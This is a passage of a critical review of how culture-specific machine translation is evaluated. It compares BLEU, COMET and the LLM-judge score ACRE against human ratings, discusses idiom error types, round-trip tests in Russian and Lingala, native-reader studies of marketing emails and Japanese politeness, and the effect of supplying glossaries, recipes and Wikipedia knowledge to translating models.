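The sentences come from bilingual regional literature, folklore and film subtitles, and from bilingual news, documentaries and official publicity. GPT-5 searched the Chinese for idioms, slang and other culture-specific items, with instructions to pick too many rather than too few. Trained annotators cut about 12,000 candidates to 7,959. They marked each item in both languages and wrote a one-sentence explanation of its meaning. About 32% of the items are idioms, proverbs and other figurative language, 30% concern society, 20% material culture, 10% ecology and 8% religion.

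The average item takes up fewer than four of the 23 characters in its sentence, so a score for the whole sentence depends mostly on the other words.

The researchers tested three specialised translation models (NLLB-200-3.3B, MADLAD-400-10B and Hunyuan-MT-7B) and six language models: Llama-3.1-8B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1. The paper is evidently a draft, because its tables of system scores contain only dashes and part of its appendix is placeholder Latin. Its useful results are about the scoring methods rather than the systems.

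### How well the scores agree with people

People judged whether each translation expressed the marked item correctly. The table shows the correlation between each score and their judgements, measured by Pearson's r, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship.

| Score | What it compares | r |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences shared with the reference | 0.30 |
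| chrF++ | Character and word sequences shared with the reference | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | Vectors of the words with those in the reference | 0.28 |
| COMET | Source, translation and reference, using a network trained on human ratings | 0.45 |
| MetricX-QE | Source and translation only, using a similar network | 0.25 |
| ACRE (the researchers' own) | Translation with the annotators' explanation of the item | 0.68 |

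COMET, the best of the standard scores, accounts for about 20% of the variation in human judgements, and BLEU accounts for 9%. These shares are the squares of each score's correlation (r) with those judgements.

These scores work better for comparing systems than for judging single translations. In *Beyond Literal Mapping* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people scored 7,530 translations between Chinese and English by ten systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NLLB. On one part of the test, 95 Chinese sentences with idioms, COMET's averages put 39 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as people did. For single translations, its correlation with human scores was 0.64. That is higher than in CulT-Eval, probably because people here rated the whole translation and not just the item.

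COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, ordered only 22 of the 45 pairs of systems correctly, about as many as chance would. Yet its correlation with human judgments across the ten systems was 0.97. This can happen if one or two systems are so bad that any score puts them far below the rest. A high correlation across systems is therefore weak evidence that a score can tell good systems apart.

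### A wrong translation with a high score

Han and colleagues give the example of *chi ruan bu chi ying* (吃软不吃硬), literally "eats soft, not hard", which describes someone who yields to persuasion but not to pressure. The reference translation is "amenable to coaxing but not coercion". One system produced "better to persuasion than force", which scored 32.1 on BLEU and 0.83 on COMET. Han and colleagues count this as an error, but the phrase is clumsy rather than literal, and its meaning is about right.

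Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, give a clearer case. A dying father describes his life with the idiom *shen wu changchu* (身无长处), which means that he has lived in poverty. The translation reads the characters one by one:

- **Translation:** "I have no merits in this life, I have not left anything for you."
- **A possible reference:** "I have been poor all my life, I have not left anything for you."

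The English is fluent, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that a poor man has become a worthless one. Ignoring punctuation, the translation shares 10 of its 14 words with this reference, 8 of its 13 two-word runs, 6 of 12 three-word runs and 5 of 11 four-word runs. Its BLEU score is

100 × (0.71 × 0.62 × 0.50 × 0.45)^¼ ≈ 56

which is well above the 32.1 for the clumsy but acceptable phrase about persuasion.

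This is one sentence with an invented reference, but Yang and colleagues also measured how often scores go wrong. They compared pairs of translations of the same Chinese sentence, one that translated the idiom well and one with an error. BLEU scored the good translation higher 68% of the time and COMET 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Which errors are common, and which ones scores catch

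Han and colleagues sort errors in culture-specific items into seven types:

- **Omission:** the item is missing.
- **Literalisation:** the words survive but their conventional meaning doesn't.
- **Sense error:** the translation has the wrong meaning or refers to the wrong thing.
- **Neutralisation:** a general expression replaces a specific one.
- **Mis-substitution:** the replacement from the target culture is misleading.
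- **Pragmatic shift:** politeness or the relationship between speakers changes.
- **Over-interpretation:** the translation adds explanations or judgements that the source lacks.

Annotators give each faulty translation one label. If several apply, they choose the one that comes first in a fixed order, which starts with omission and ends with over-interpretation, so the counts understate how often the later types occur.

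Yang and colleagues collected 900 Chinese-to-English translations of texts containing idioms from nine systems, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Google Translate and Qwen2.5. The texts came from news, Wikipedia, social media and other web pages. About half of the translations (452) had an error in the idiom.

| Error in the idiom | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 128 | 28% |
| Partial translation | 105 | 23% |
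| Literal translation | 90 | 20% |
| Missing or left in Chinese | 74 | 16% |
| Other, or more than one | 55 | 12% |

The weakest systems made many of these errors. mT0-13B, an open model from 2022, often left idioms out, while GPT-4 made an error in 28% of cases. The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer. The boundaries between error types are also uncertain, since the annotators' agreement on the category was only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, translating an idiom for insincere affection as "false" could count as either a mistranslation or a partial translation.

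An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that automatic scores can detect overly literal translations, but less reliably than other mistranslations. They had GPT-4o insert specific errors into correct translations, then rated both versions with three scores that use no reference. The scores were higher for the correct version than for a literal one 65% to 73% of the time, compared with 73% to 80% for other mistranslations. This suggests that Han and colleagues go too far in saying that BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and COMET all react to omission but not to literalisation or over-interpretation.

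### How ACRE works

Han and colleagues' own score, Anchored Cultural Realization Evaluation (ACRE), uses a model judge, Grok-4.1-fast. The judge works in four steps:

1. It sorts the item. A dish or an institution must refer to exactly the same thing in English, whereas an idiom or slang term only needs the same meaning and effect.
2. It compares the translation with the annotators' explanation of the item and declares it valid or invalid.
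3. It rates a valid translation from 1 to 5 for fidelity, meaning how much of the nuance and force survives.
4. It rates the translation from 1 to 5 for clarity to an English reader who knows nothing about Chinese culture.

The score is

ACRE = V × (α × fidelity + β × clarity)

where V is 1 for a valid translation and 0 for an invalid one. The weights α and β depend on the type of item, but the paper doesn't give their values.

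Suppose both weights are 0.5. A translation that turns a pipa into a banjo is invalid and gets 0, however good the English. "She is playing the pipa" might get 5 for fidelity but only 2 for clarity, because unexplained Chinese words are penalised under the instructions, for a total of 3.5. "She is playing the pipa, a Chinese lute" could get 5. Translators who explain therefore have an advantage under ACRE. But the list of errors includes over-interpretation, so the same explanation could raise the score and also count as a mistake.

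### Where ACRE's advantage comes from

ACRE's correlation of 0.68 is well above COMET's 0.45, but it leaves more than half of the variation in human judgements unexplained. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B's translations, the correlation was 0.88. Withholding the explanation of the item from the judge lowered it most, to 0.62. It fell to 0.76 without the validity check and to 0.85 without the reference. The paper doesn't say why agreement was so much higher in this test than in the main one.

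Part of ACRE's lead may come simply from using a language model as the judge, since Han and colleagues did not compare it with any other language-model judge. On the 95 idiom sentences in Tian and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with a simple instruction and no reference translation reached a correlation of 0.83 for single translations, compared with 0.64 for COMET.

ACRE also has an arithmetic advantage over COMET if the human judgement is a plain yes or no, as the paper's definition suggests, because ACRE gives invalid translations a zero and COMET doesn't. For example, with two correct and two wrong translations, a score that gives the correct ones 0.9 and 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.4 separates them perfectly, but its correlation with the human judgement (r) is only 0.83. Scores of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0 separate them no better, but r rises to 0.99.

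It is also unclear how high the correlation could go, because the paper doesn't report agreement between its annotators, whereas Yuan and colleagues did for CanMT.

ACRE can also miss literal or flattened translations, the error its designers complain about. Under the validity check's instructions, the judge must not penalise such a translation if it refers to the right concept. A literally translated idiom can therefore pass, and it may then score well on clarity because that step doesn't include the explanation. The fidelity rating should lower the total, but it can't bring it to zero.

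A more practical limit is that someone has to write an explanation for every item. Web search might replace that work, and Tian and colleagues built a judge that can use it to look up unfamiliar expressions. Removing the search lowered the judge's combined agreement with people by 5.1 points out of 100 for Chinese-to-English translation, but by only 0.5 for English-to-Chinese. Search helps most with new slang, which may have appeared after the judge was trained.

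### Sending a text through English and back

Most languages have no references and few people available to write explanations. One alternative is to translate a text into English and back, then compare the result with the original. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) proposes this as a general test of multilingual ability. *Metrics for Cultural Semantic Integrity in LLMs* (Litvinova and Zavarzina, 2026) uses it to compare Russian with Lingala, a low-resource language of central Africa.

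The study used 483 texts in each language, mostly between 74 and 244 words long. The Russian texts were descriptions and stories by native speakers. Each Lingala text was made by joining six consecutive lines from a collection of short lines. GPT-4o-mini translated every text into English and back, with its randomness set to zero. OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small then turned each text into a vector meant to represent its meaning.

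Call the vector of the original e and the vector of the returned text e′. The study has three measures:

- **Semantic self-similarity** = cos(e, e′), the same cosine measure that Translation Tangles used to compare a translation with its reference.
- **Neighbourhood preservation** = |N ∩ N′| ÷ |N ∪ N′|. Here N is the set of 20 texts in the same language closest to the original, and N′ is the set closest to the returned version. The measure divides the number of texts in both sets by the number in either.
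- **Drift along an axis** = cos(e′, a) − cos(e, a). The axis a runs from the average vector of some negative words to the average vector of some positive ones. In Russian these include the words for "betrayal" and "honesty", and in Lingala those for "bad" and "good".

| Median | Russian | Lingala |
|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity | 0.926 | 0.317 |
| Neighbourhood preservation | 0.429 | 0.081 |
| Drift towards the positive end | 0.003 | 0.036 |

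If m of the 20 neighbours stay the same, neighbourhood preservation is m ÷ (40 − m). The median Russian text therefore kept 12 of its neighbours (12 ÷ 28 = 0.429) and the median Lingala text kept 3 (3 ÷ 37 = 0.081), compared with about 1 expected by chance.

The researchers conclude that passing Russian texts through English preserves their general meaning but changes how they relate to one another, while for Lingala texts even the general meaning breaks down. They also consider the drift a separate bias because it isn't correlated with the loss of neighbours.

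### Is the ruler weaker in Lingala?

Litvinova and Zavarzina acknowledge that the embedding model may represent some languages less well than others. They argue that this doesn't undermine their results, because they compare each text only with its own returned version. But the same model embeds both texts, so if it represents Lingala badly, the distance between two Lingala texts is unreliable too.

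The direction of the distortion is hard to predict. A model that handles Lingala poorly might place all Lingala texts close together, which would raise self-similarity. It might also compare texts by spelling and punctuation instead of meaning, which could lower self-similarity. The Lingala originals had no capitals or punctuation, and GPT-4o-mini may have added both. The Russian texts had no such mismatch by design.

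*Metrics for Cultural Semantic Integrity in LLMs* prints only one returned Lingala text, and it is in Spanish, beginning "Mi retorné al país de dos maneras". The paper calls the text fluent and discusses its change in moral tone without mentioning the language. If this happened often, the study was largely comparing Lingala originals with Spanish texts, which would lower self-similarity even if the meaning had survived. Three quarters of the Lingala texts scored below 0.39, so whatever lowered the scores affected most of them. Writing in the wrong language is a serious failure by GPT-4o-mini, but it isn't evidence that English distorts Lingala meanings.

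A language check on the returned texts would show how common this was. To test the embedding model, Lingala speakers could paraphrase some of the texts without any translation. If the model also gave those paraphrases a similarity of about 0.3, the low scores would be weak evidence about translation. Testing whether English has any special effect would also require sending the texts through another language, such as French.

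Even with a perfect embedding model, a literal translation could still match the original when translated back, as the copied word "cannoli" could in Burkert and colleagues' test. For example, "Speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives" translates directly back into the Chinese saying.

### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it detects | What it needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or character overlap (BLEU, chrF) | Missing text | References | Literal errors, and good translations in different words |
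| Trained scores with references (COMET) | Differences in average quality between systems | References and a model trained on human ratings | One wrong item in an otherwise good sentence |
| Trained scores without references (COMETKiwi, MetricX-QE) | Very bad systems | A model trained on human ratings | Figurative meaning |
| General model judge | Many errors of meaning in single translations | A capable model, and human ratings to check it | New slang and items the judge doesn't know |
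| Judge with explanations (ACRE) | Wrong meaning in a marked item | Annotators to mark and explain each item | Literal or flattened wording that passes the validity check |
| Round trip with embeddings | Large changes in a whole text | A translation model and embeddings that work in the language | Literal translations, and weak embeddings |
| Keyword lists | Added or missing words on the list | References and a list | Anything not on the list, plus many false alarms |

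## What native readers say about localised text in fifteen languages and in Japanese

Automatic scores catch many mistranslated idioms, but they can't show whether an advert would amuse a customer or put them off. The data company Appen asked native readers instead. In a pilot study, *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren and Holland, 2025), 22 people rated three unnamed models' translations of three English marketing emails into about 20 languages. A larger Appen study in February 2026 tested seven named models in 15 languages, with five native speakers rating the translations in each language, according to Slator's *Cultural Localization Remains a Weak Spot for AI Translation, Appen Says* (2026).

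### Five emails and 25 phrases

The larger study had seven models translate each of five marketing emails for use in a particular country. The emails advertised a cheese shop's Valentine's gifts, a deodorant for the New Year, mugs for cat lovers, swimwear for Labor Day and a birthday treat from a bakery. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Medium 3.1, DeepSeek V3.1, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 4 and Aya Expanse 8B, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026.

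Raters read the English and the translation, and imagined getting the translation in their own inbox. They used four grades:

- **3:** very close to natural, native and culturally appropriate.
- **2:** a little awkward or non-native, but usable without embarrassing the company.
- **1:** noticeable errors, though the main ideas come through.
- **0:** serious failures that would leave the reader disappointed, confused or offended.

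They also graded 25 phrases one by one, with an extra option for a phrase left untranslated.

| Category | Phrases | Examples | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 4 | "Labor Day", "Valentine's Day" | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | 13 | "cheesemongers", "swipe right", "Zoom call" | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 4 | "cat's pajamas", "icing on the cake" | 1.65 |
| Puns | 4 | "scent-sational", "Will you brie mine?" | 1.45 |

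This fits the CanMT results, where place names were easier than sayings. But with only four idioms and four puns, one unusually hard phrase could shift a category's average a lot. The cultural concepts also include "Happy Birthday" and "birthday present", which hardly test cultural knowledge.

Whole emails received an average grade of 1.68, with GPT-5 scoring 2.10, Claude Sonnet 4 1.97 and Mistral Medium 3.1 1.84. For the phrases, a statistical model estimated each system's odds of reaching any given grade or better, adjusting for differences among raters and among phrases. The table compares these odds with those of the weakest system.

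| Model | Odds relative to Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 | 2.4 |

The researchers put the first three in a top tier because they found no significant difference between them. They also found no significant difference between Mistral and DeepSeek, so the tier's boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

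Models seldom left a phrase in English. The estimates imply a rate of around 1% for idioms and puns, and well under 1% for holidays and cultural concepts. Idioms had the highest rate of any category, and Aya Expanse had the highest of any model. The analysis treats an untranslated phrase as worse than a serious failure, which is too harsh in some cases. For example, a reader might prefer "Koozie" (a branded foam sleeve for keeping a drink cold) to an invented word, as with the pipa.

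### Differences between languages

Phrases in Mandarin got the best grades and those in Hindi the worst. Mandarin did significantly better than eight languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, but no other pair of languages differed significantly. Swahili and Spanish got almost the same grades.

These ratings don't show that the models handle Swahili as well as Spanish. Different people rated each language, so five lenient Swahili speakers could have given weaker translations equally high scores. All five Hindi raters were also men and all five Afrikaans raters were women, which could have affected how they rated adverts for deodorant and swimwear.

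The pilot shows how unstable such rankings can be. Mandarin scored 47%, second from the bottom, while Korean (86%) and Japanese (85%) led. Each of these three languages had only three evaluations. Van Doren and Holland partly blamed the Chinese script for Mandarin's low score, and said Japanese and Korean have small character sets that are easy to split into tokens. But Japanese text also uses many Chinese characters, and the larger study found no independent effect of script.

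Both studies also start from English emails, mostly American ones. They show how well models convey American holidays and jokes to readers in other countries, but give little evidence of what the models know about Indian or Kenyan life.

### Grammatical, but wrong for the customer

"Will you brie mine?" works in English because "brie" sounds like "be". For Italian, two of the pilot's models wrote the equivalent of "Do you want to be my cheese?" and the third wrote the equivalent of "Will you be my Brie?" Both translations are grammatical, but they lose the pun, and without it there is no reason to mention cheese in a love note. The Italian reader found the first version amusing but probably inappropriate, and the second confusing.

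This reader suggested *Vuoi essere la mia fontina d'ispirazione?* instead. Fontina is an Italian cheese, and the word resembles *fonte* (source), so the question also means something like "Will you be my little source of inspiration?" This communicative translation replaces the English pun with an Italian one that has the same effect, whereas the models translated more literally.

A model can also pick a real expression with the wrong associations. In German, models translated "cat's meow", old American slang for something excellent, as *Katzenjammer*, literally the wailing of cats. The word has a sad, negative sense, and the German reader was sure that no shop would want it in an advert. A Swedish translation handled "feline good" much better, turning it into *spinna av glädje*, "purr with joy".

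Appen concludes that translations handle grammar better than culture. The examples support this, but the scores don't measure it, because neither study grades grammar separately. In the pilot, suitability for the audience even scored slightly higher (70%) than faithfulness to the meaning (66%), and a failed pun can lower both scores.

Appen also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human annotation. Appen's *Is AI ready to translate unsupervised?* promotes the pilot as showing "why human oversight is key". The larger study's design is still reasonable. It names the models, has five people rate each translation, grades the difficult phrases separately and makes the ratings public.

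The study's main weakness is that the raters graded no human translations. A professional might also score below 3 on a pun that has no equivalent. Even the reader who came up with the fontina line called it "Probably not the best wordplay". The study therefore shows that these models' translations could be better, but not how much better a human translator would do.

### A polite email in Japanese

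Every office email has a level of politeness, and a Japanese writer has to choose verb forms that express it. English verbs don't mark respect for the reader. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), systems translating from English often sound too casual or misuse honorifics.

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, tested whether a better prompt helps. American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional emails to a supervisor: a request for a deadline extension, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. GPT-4.5 translated each one with three prompts:

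1. The **plain prompt** only asked for a Japanese translation.
2. The **audience prompt** cast the model as an experienced business translator. It explained that an American was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite tone.
3. The **instructional prompt** added rules, such as using the supervisor's family name and job title, avoiding direct refusals and apologising more often.

The researchers first counted features of the language in all five emails. The table gives a selection.

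| Feature | English originals | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Instructional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Family names | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Phrasing centred on the writer ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensifiers ("terribly sorry") | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Softening devices, all types | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 removed nearly every "I", as Japanese normally requires, but it kept first names and only added respectful endings such as *-san*. With the audience prompt, it switched to family names, even though that prompt has no rule about names. GPT-4.5 had therefore learned the convention but didn't apply it until the prompt described the reader, which is a knowledge-application gap. In practice, the model may not have the family name, because English emails often give only the first name.

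Directness hardly changed, and the total number of softening devices fell with the first two prompts before recovering with the third. Tenzer and colleagues point out that the type of softening also changed. With the instructional prompt, the request for an extension includes "my failure to check properly". In the English original, the writer apologises for the inconvenience but attributes the delay to an outdated dashboard. The added phrase may be good manners in Japanese, but with it the writer admits a fault that the original doesn't mention.

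### Small gains with readers

In the second part, 50 native Japanese speakers rated all 15 translations in random order without seeing the English. They judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, and whether they would act on the email.

| | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Instructional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
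| Willingness to comply | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts scored higher than the plain one on appropriateness, and they did not differ significantly from each other. On willingness to comply, only the instructional prompt scored significantly higher than the plain one.

Tenzer and colleagues call the audience prompt's translations "markedly more appropriate", but readers rated them only 0.20 points higher, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The plain translations already scored well above the scale's midpoint of 4, even though they addressed a supervisor by first name. Changes that look large in counts of language features made only a modest difference to readers' ratings.

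The standard deviations for appropriateness (0.83, 0.91 and 0.84) don't support the paper's suggestion that readers agreed more as the prompts improved. Readers' answers about politeness, directness and formality were almost interchangeable, with an internal consistency of 0.97 out of 1. They seem to have given one general impression three times, so we can't tell from the ratings which convention mattered to them.

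A Japanese email by a native writer would have shown how much room for improvement remained. The design of *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) could supply this comparison. Native writers rewrote emails by learners of Japanese, and about 770 people rated each set, with each person reading only one email. Language models also rated the emails, to test how closely their ratings match those of human readers.

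### When longer prompts don't help

GPT-4.5 is a large model, and Japanese has plenty of training text. Fong and Hayashi (2026), in *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation*, tried cultural prompts on a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to translate casual and business conversations between Japanese and English. They started with a basic prompt and added instructions to use the context, match the level of formality, and suit a Japanese or North American audience.

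The gains were inconsistent. The automatic COMET score for casual English-to-Japanese dialogue rose from 0.727 with the basic prompt to 0.805 with context and culture instructions, then fell to 0.776 with all the instructions combined. Business dialogue did best with the basic prompt in both directions. From English to Japanese, 92% of the business translations were usable with the basic prompt, compared with 72% with all the instructions. The unusable translations had problems such as missing, untranslated or romanised text.

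In a manual check of selected dialogues, unnatural style made up 46% of the errors in English-to-Japanese translation and 26% in the other direction. Prompts sometimes changed the number of errors but hardly affected the mix of types. The unnatural style category is very broad, covering both word-for-word translations and monotonous replies such as "yeah", where Japanese speakers would vary their acknowledgements. Fong and Hayashi also didn't measure agreement between annotators.

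In *How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?*, 132 Czech readers rated translations from Spanish by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and preferred those produced with simple prompts to those produced with detailed ones. But they rated naturalness and grammar, whereas Tenzer and colleagues' readers rated suitability for a supervisor. A detailed prompt could make a text more suitable for a supervisor but less natural or grammatical. These studies don't establish a general rule about prompt length, but naming the reader in the prompt takes little effort and worked with GPT-4.5.

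### Why conventions need readers

A tester can look up what a pipa is and mark "banjo" as a mistranslation without asking anyone how the sentence feels. Conventions are also partly factual. For example, a tester can learn from a handbook that Japanese employees address a supervisor by family name and title, and can use a program to check whether a translation does so.

But whether an email sounds rude depends on how people react to it, and no handbook gives the strength of that reaction. The readers' scores show that first names didn't ruin the plain translations, as someone relying on the feature counts alone would have expected them to. Feature counts can explain why two translations differ, but finding out how much the difference matters requires readers.

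Readers can also disagree without either being wrong. In the pilot, a Mandarin reader objected to *guanggun jie* (光棍节) as a translation of "Singles' Day" because *guanggun* is impolite slang for single men. But it is a common Chinese name for the holiday, and another reader might find the suggested *danshen ri* (单身日) less natural. With so few evaluations, one person's objection can lower the score for a whole language.

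### What an average hides

The larger Appen study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall alpha was 0.45, so ratings of the same translation differed 55% as much as ratings picked at random. Agreement was lowest for puns.

The researchers suggest that cultural interpretation varies more in languages with a low alpha, such as Hindi and Mandarin. Their second measure, Gwet's AC2, estimates chance agreement in another way, and its results differ.

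| Language | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Afrikaans | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Mandarin | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Hindi | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Hindi has almost the lowest alpha and the highest AC2 of all 15 languages. Alpha can be low simply because most translations get similar grades, so little disagreement is expected by chance. This may be true of Mandarin, where grades were high. The AC2 values are also very imprecise, so the study can't show which language's readers disagree most.

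A company can't decide what to do with a particular email from an agreement score alone, even a good one. Suppose five readers all give one translation a 2, and give another 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0. Both average 2, but the first needs some polishing, while the second pleases three readers and confuses or offends one. If that reader's reaction is common in their age group or region, the company may lose many customers there.

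An average can also combine groups of readers with different preferences. Professors found Ito's Japanese translation of *Dream of the Red Chamber* much more readable than students did, and the translation's average score matched neither group's view. In the Appen pilot, the Spanish readers came from Spain, Mexico, the Dominican Republic and the United States, but the study reports one score for Spanish.

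Some disagreement among native raters is error. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how appropriate models' Arabic answers are, examined the 50 answers on which raters differed most, all of which had received both a 1 and a 5, the ends of the scale. An answer about whether a man can marry two women got 1, 1 and 5 because the raters differed in how closely they examined it under religious law. An answer about the right age for a daughter to live with her boyfriend got the same scores, but the researchers attributed that split to a rater's mistake. Both answers average 2.33, so only the reasons for the scores distinguish a disagreement worth knowing about from a mistake that should be corrected.

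A test with a single reader per language can't reveal any of this. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* usefully scores a translation's fit to its purpose separately from its general quality, but it had only one annotator for each of its five languages. In *JuICE* (2026), a test of cultural errors in models' answers, two native speakers each mark the words they consider wrong, explain why and rate the severity, then check each other's marks. For the Italian email, this method would record that "be my cheese" is the problem and why, which an editor can use more easily than a grade of 1.4.

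## Supplying the missing knowledge: menus, rock art, proper names and pictures

Once an editor knows which words in a translation are wrong, they can give the model the missing fact and have it translate the sentence again. This also tests whether missing knowledge caused the error. If a model writes "banjo" until the prompt explains what a pipa is, and "pipa" afterwards, the lack of that knowledge was probably the cause. If it still writes "banjo", something else must be wrong, such as a failure to connect the explanation with the word in the sentence.

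Fixing an error with a hint doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge, though, because the hint also draws attention to the item. Yuan and colleagues' two-stage method, in which a model explains an item before translating it, adds no outside information but still seems to help some models. A good test therefore compares the effect of outside information with that of the model's own explanation.

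### Names and explanations from Wikipedia

Yao and colleagues made this comparison with CAMT, a collection they first posted in 2023. It has 6,948 sentences containing 6,983 different culture-specific items, and pairs English with Chinese, French, Spanish, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. For each item, they searched Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, for names in the other language, and took an explanation from the opening of the item's Wikipedia article. They then had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B translate English sentences into Chinese with different additions to the prompt.

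The table gives the results for GPT-3.5. The first score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely some part of the translation matches a known Chinese name. The other scores are the share of translations in which GPT-4o rated the item easier to understand than in the human reference translation.

| Added to the prompt | Match with a known name | Easier than the reference | Easier, for items with no established Chinese name |
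|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.2 | 33.2% | 31.7% |
| Chinese name | 84.0 | 35.6% | – |
| Wikipedia explanation | 67.1 | 35.8% | 41.3% |
| The model's own explanation | 67.7 | 36.7% | 36.5% |

Supplying the name raised the first score the most, but the answer key apparently came from the same Wikidata entries, so the model could score well by copying. A copied name doesn't always help the reader. Wikidata's Chinese name for polenta only imitates the sound of the Italian word, and GPT-3.5 copied it into the translation. When given an explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote "cheese corn porridge" instead, which GPT-4o and a human judge both preferred.

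For items with no Chinese name, GPT-3.5's own explanations helped about half as much as Wikipedia's, so the model seems to have had some of the missing knowledge already. But these percentages are consistent with a set of only 63 items, in which case the gains would be three translations from GPT-3.5's explanations and six from Wikipedia's.

The type of model also mattered. When the researchers put the Chinese names in front of the sentence, Llama 2's name score rose from 45.0 to 80.2, but the score of NLLB, a specialised translation model, rose only from 53.1 to 58.3. NLLB scored 78.7 when they instead replaced the English item with its Chinese name inside the sentence.

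### Recipes for dish names

A dish name can be harder to explain than an ordinary noun because it may describe something that isn't in the dish. The Chinese dish "Ants Climbing a Tree" is minced pork with vermicelli, where the bits of pork represent the ants and the noodles represent the branches. In *Cultural Adaptation of Menus*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) collected 4,275 entries from the menus of Chinese restaurants in Britain and sorted the culture-specific ones by how figurative they were: concrete ("Sweet and sour pork"), creative ("Water-boiled fish", which is served in hot chilli oil) or abstract ("Buddha Jumps Over the Wall").

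More than half of the culture-specific dishes in the test set had no detailed public description, on Wikipedia or elsewhere. The researchers therefore searched 1.4 million Chinese recipes and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the closest match. Ten native Chinese speakers fluent in English rated translations of 45 names from 0 to 10. These are GPT-4o's average ratings:

| Prompt | Concrete | Creative | Abstract |
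|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.22 | 4.23 | 3.65 |
| With a recipe | 6.18 | 5.03 | 5.93 |
| With a recipe and an instruction to describe the dish | 7.54 | 7.06 | 6.85 |

The recipe helped most with abstract names, which reveal least about the food. "Not sticky in three ways" became "Osmanthus Egg Custard" under an instruction to use neutral wording based on the ingredients, cooking method and main characteristics.

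The only scores for this instruction without a recipe are from COMET, because the raters didn't assess that version. The instruction alone raised GPT-4o's COMET score by 4.8 points on creative names and 4.3 on abstract ones, and adding a recipe brought no further gain. GPT-4o must often have been able to identify what was in the dish but translated the name literally anyway. The recipe did help with a different prompt, which asked for three versions and a choice between them. That prompt raised the score on abstract names by 0.9 points without a recipe and 7.9 with one. The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper gives GPT-4o's starting score on abstract names as 43.9 in one table and 47.5 in another.

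The raters also already knew Chinese food, so their scores don't show whether an English-speaking diner would know what to order.

Both early studies relied heavily on COMET or on GPT-4o as a judge. Later work used newer models and checked individual terms and names, which shows more directly whether the models used the supplied information in their translations.

### A glossary for rock art

Briva-Iglesias and Ferre-Fernández (2026), in *AI-assisted cultural heritage dissemination*, tested the effect of supplying terms to a model, using 1,743 words of a Spanish research article about the Atlanterra Cave in Cádiz. They translated the text into English with DeepL's older translation model, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a one-line prompt, and with Gemini plus a glossary. For the glossary version, a program searched each segment of the text for Spanish terms from a 200-entry glossary and added the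 matching entries to the prompt, with an instruction to use the English terms exactly as written.

A professional translator rated the overall quality of all 91 segments without knowing which system had produced each version. The translator then checked 194 uses of 44 glossary terms, and a second professional reviewed those decisions.

| | DeepL | Gemini | Gemini with glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
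| Overall quality (0–100) | 80.3 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Terms matching the glossary | 64.4% | 69.1% | 81.4% |
| Wrong terms | 40 | 37 | 20 |
| Inconsistent terms | 37 | 31 | 14 |
| Missing terms | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The glossary corrected a net 24 uses without a visible change in overall quality. But with one text of this length, the test could have missed a four-point rise or fall in quality.

The glossary did improve Gemini's terminology, but the improvement reveals little about Gemini's prior knowledge. The glossary translates *pinturas rupestres* as "rock paintings", while the systems without it often wrote "cave paintings". Gemini's vocabulary almost certainly already included "rock paintings", and "cave paintings" is a reasonable choice in an article about a cave. In such cases the glossary supplied a preferred term rather than missing knowledge. A museum that wants the same term on every label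 needs this kind of control, but the 12-point gain mainly measures how well Gemini follows a house style.

Gemini also departed from the glossary in 36 of the 194 uses. In a few of these, it paraphrased the term and kept the meaning, but the strict scoring counted these as errors. One of the researchers wrote the glossary, and the study has no measure of agreement between independent raters.

### Titles that can't be translated word for word

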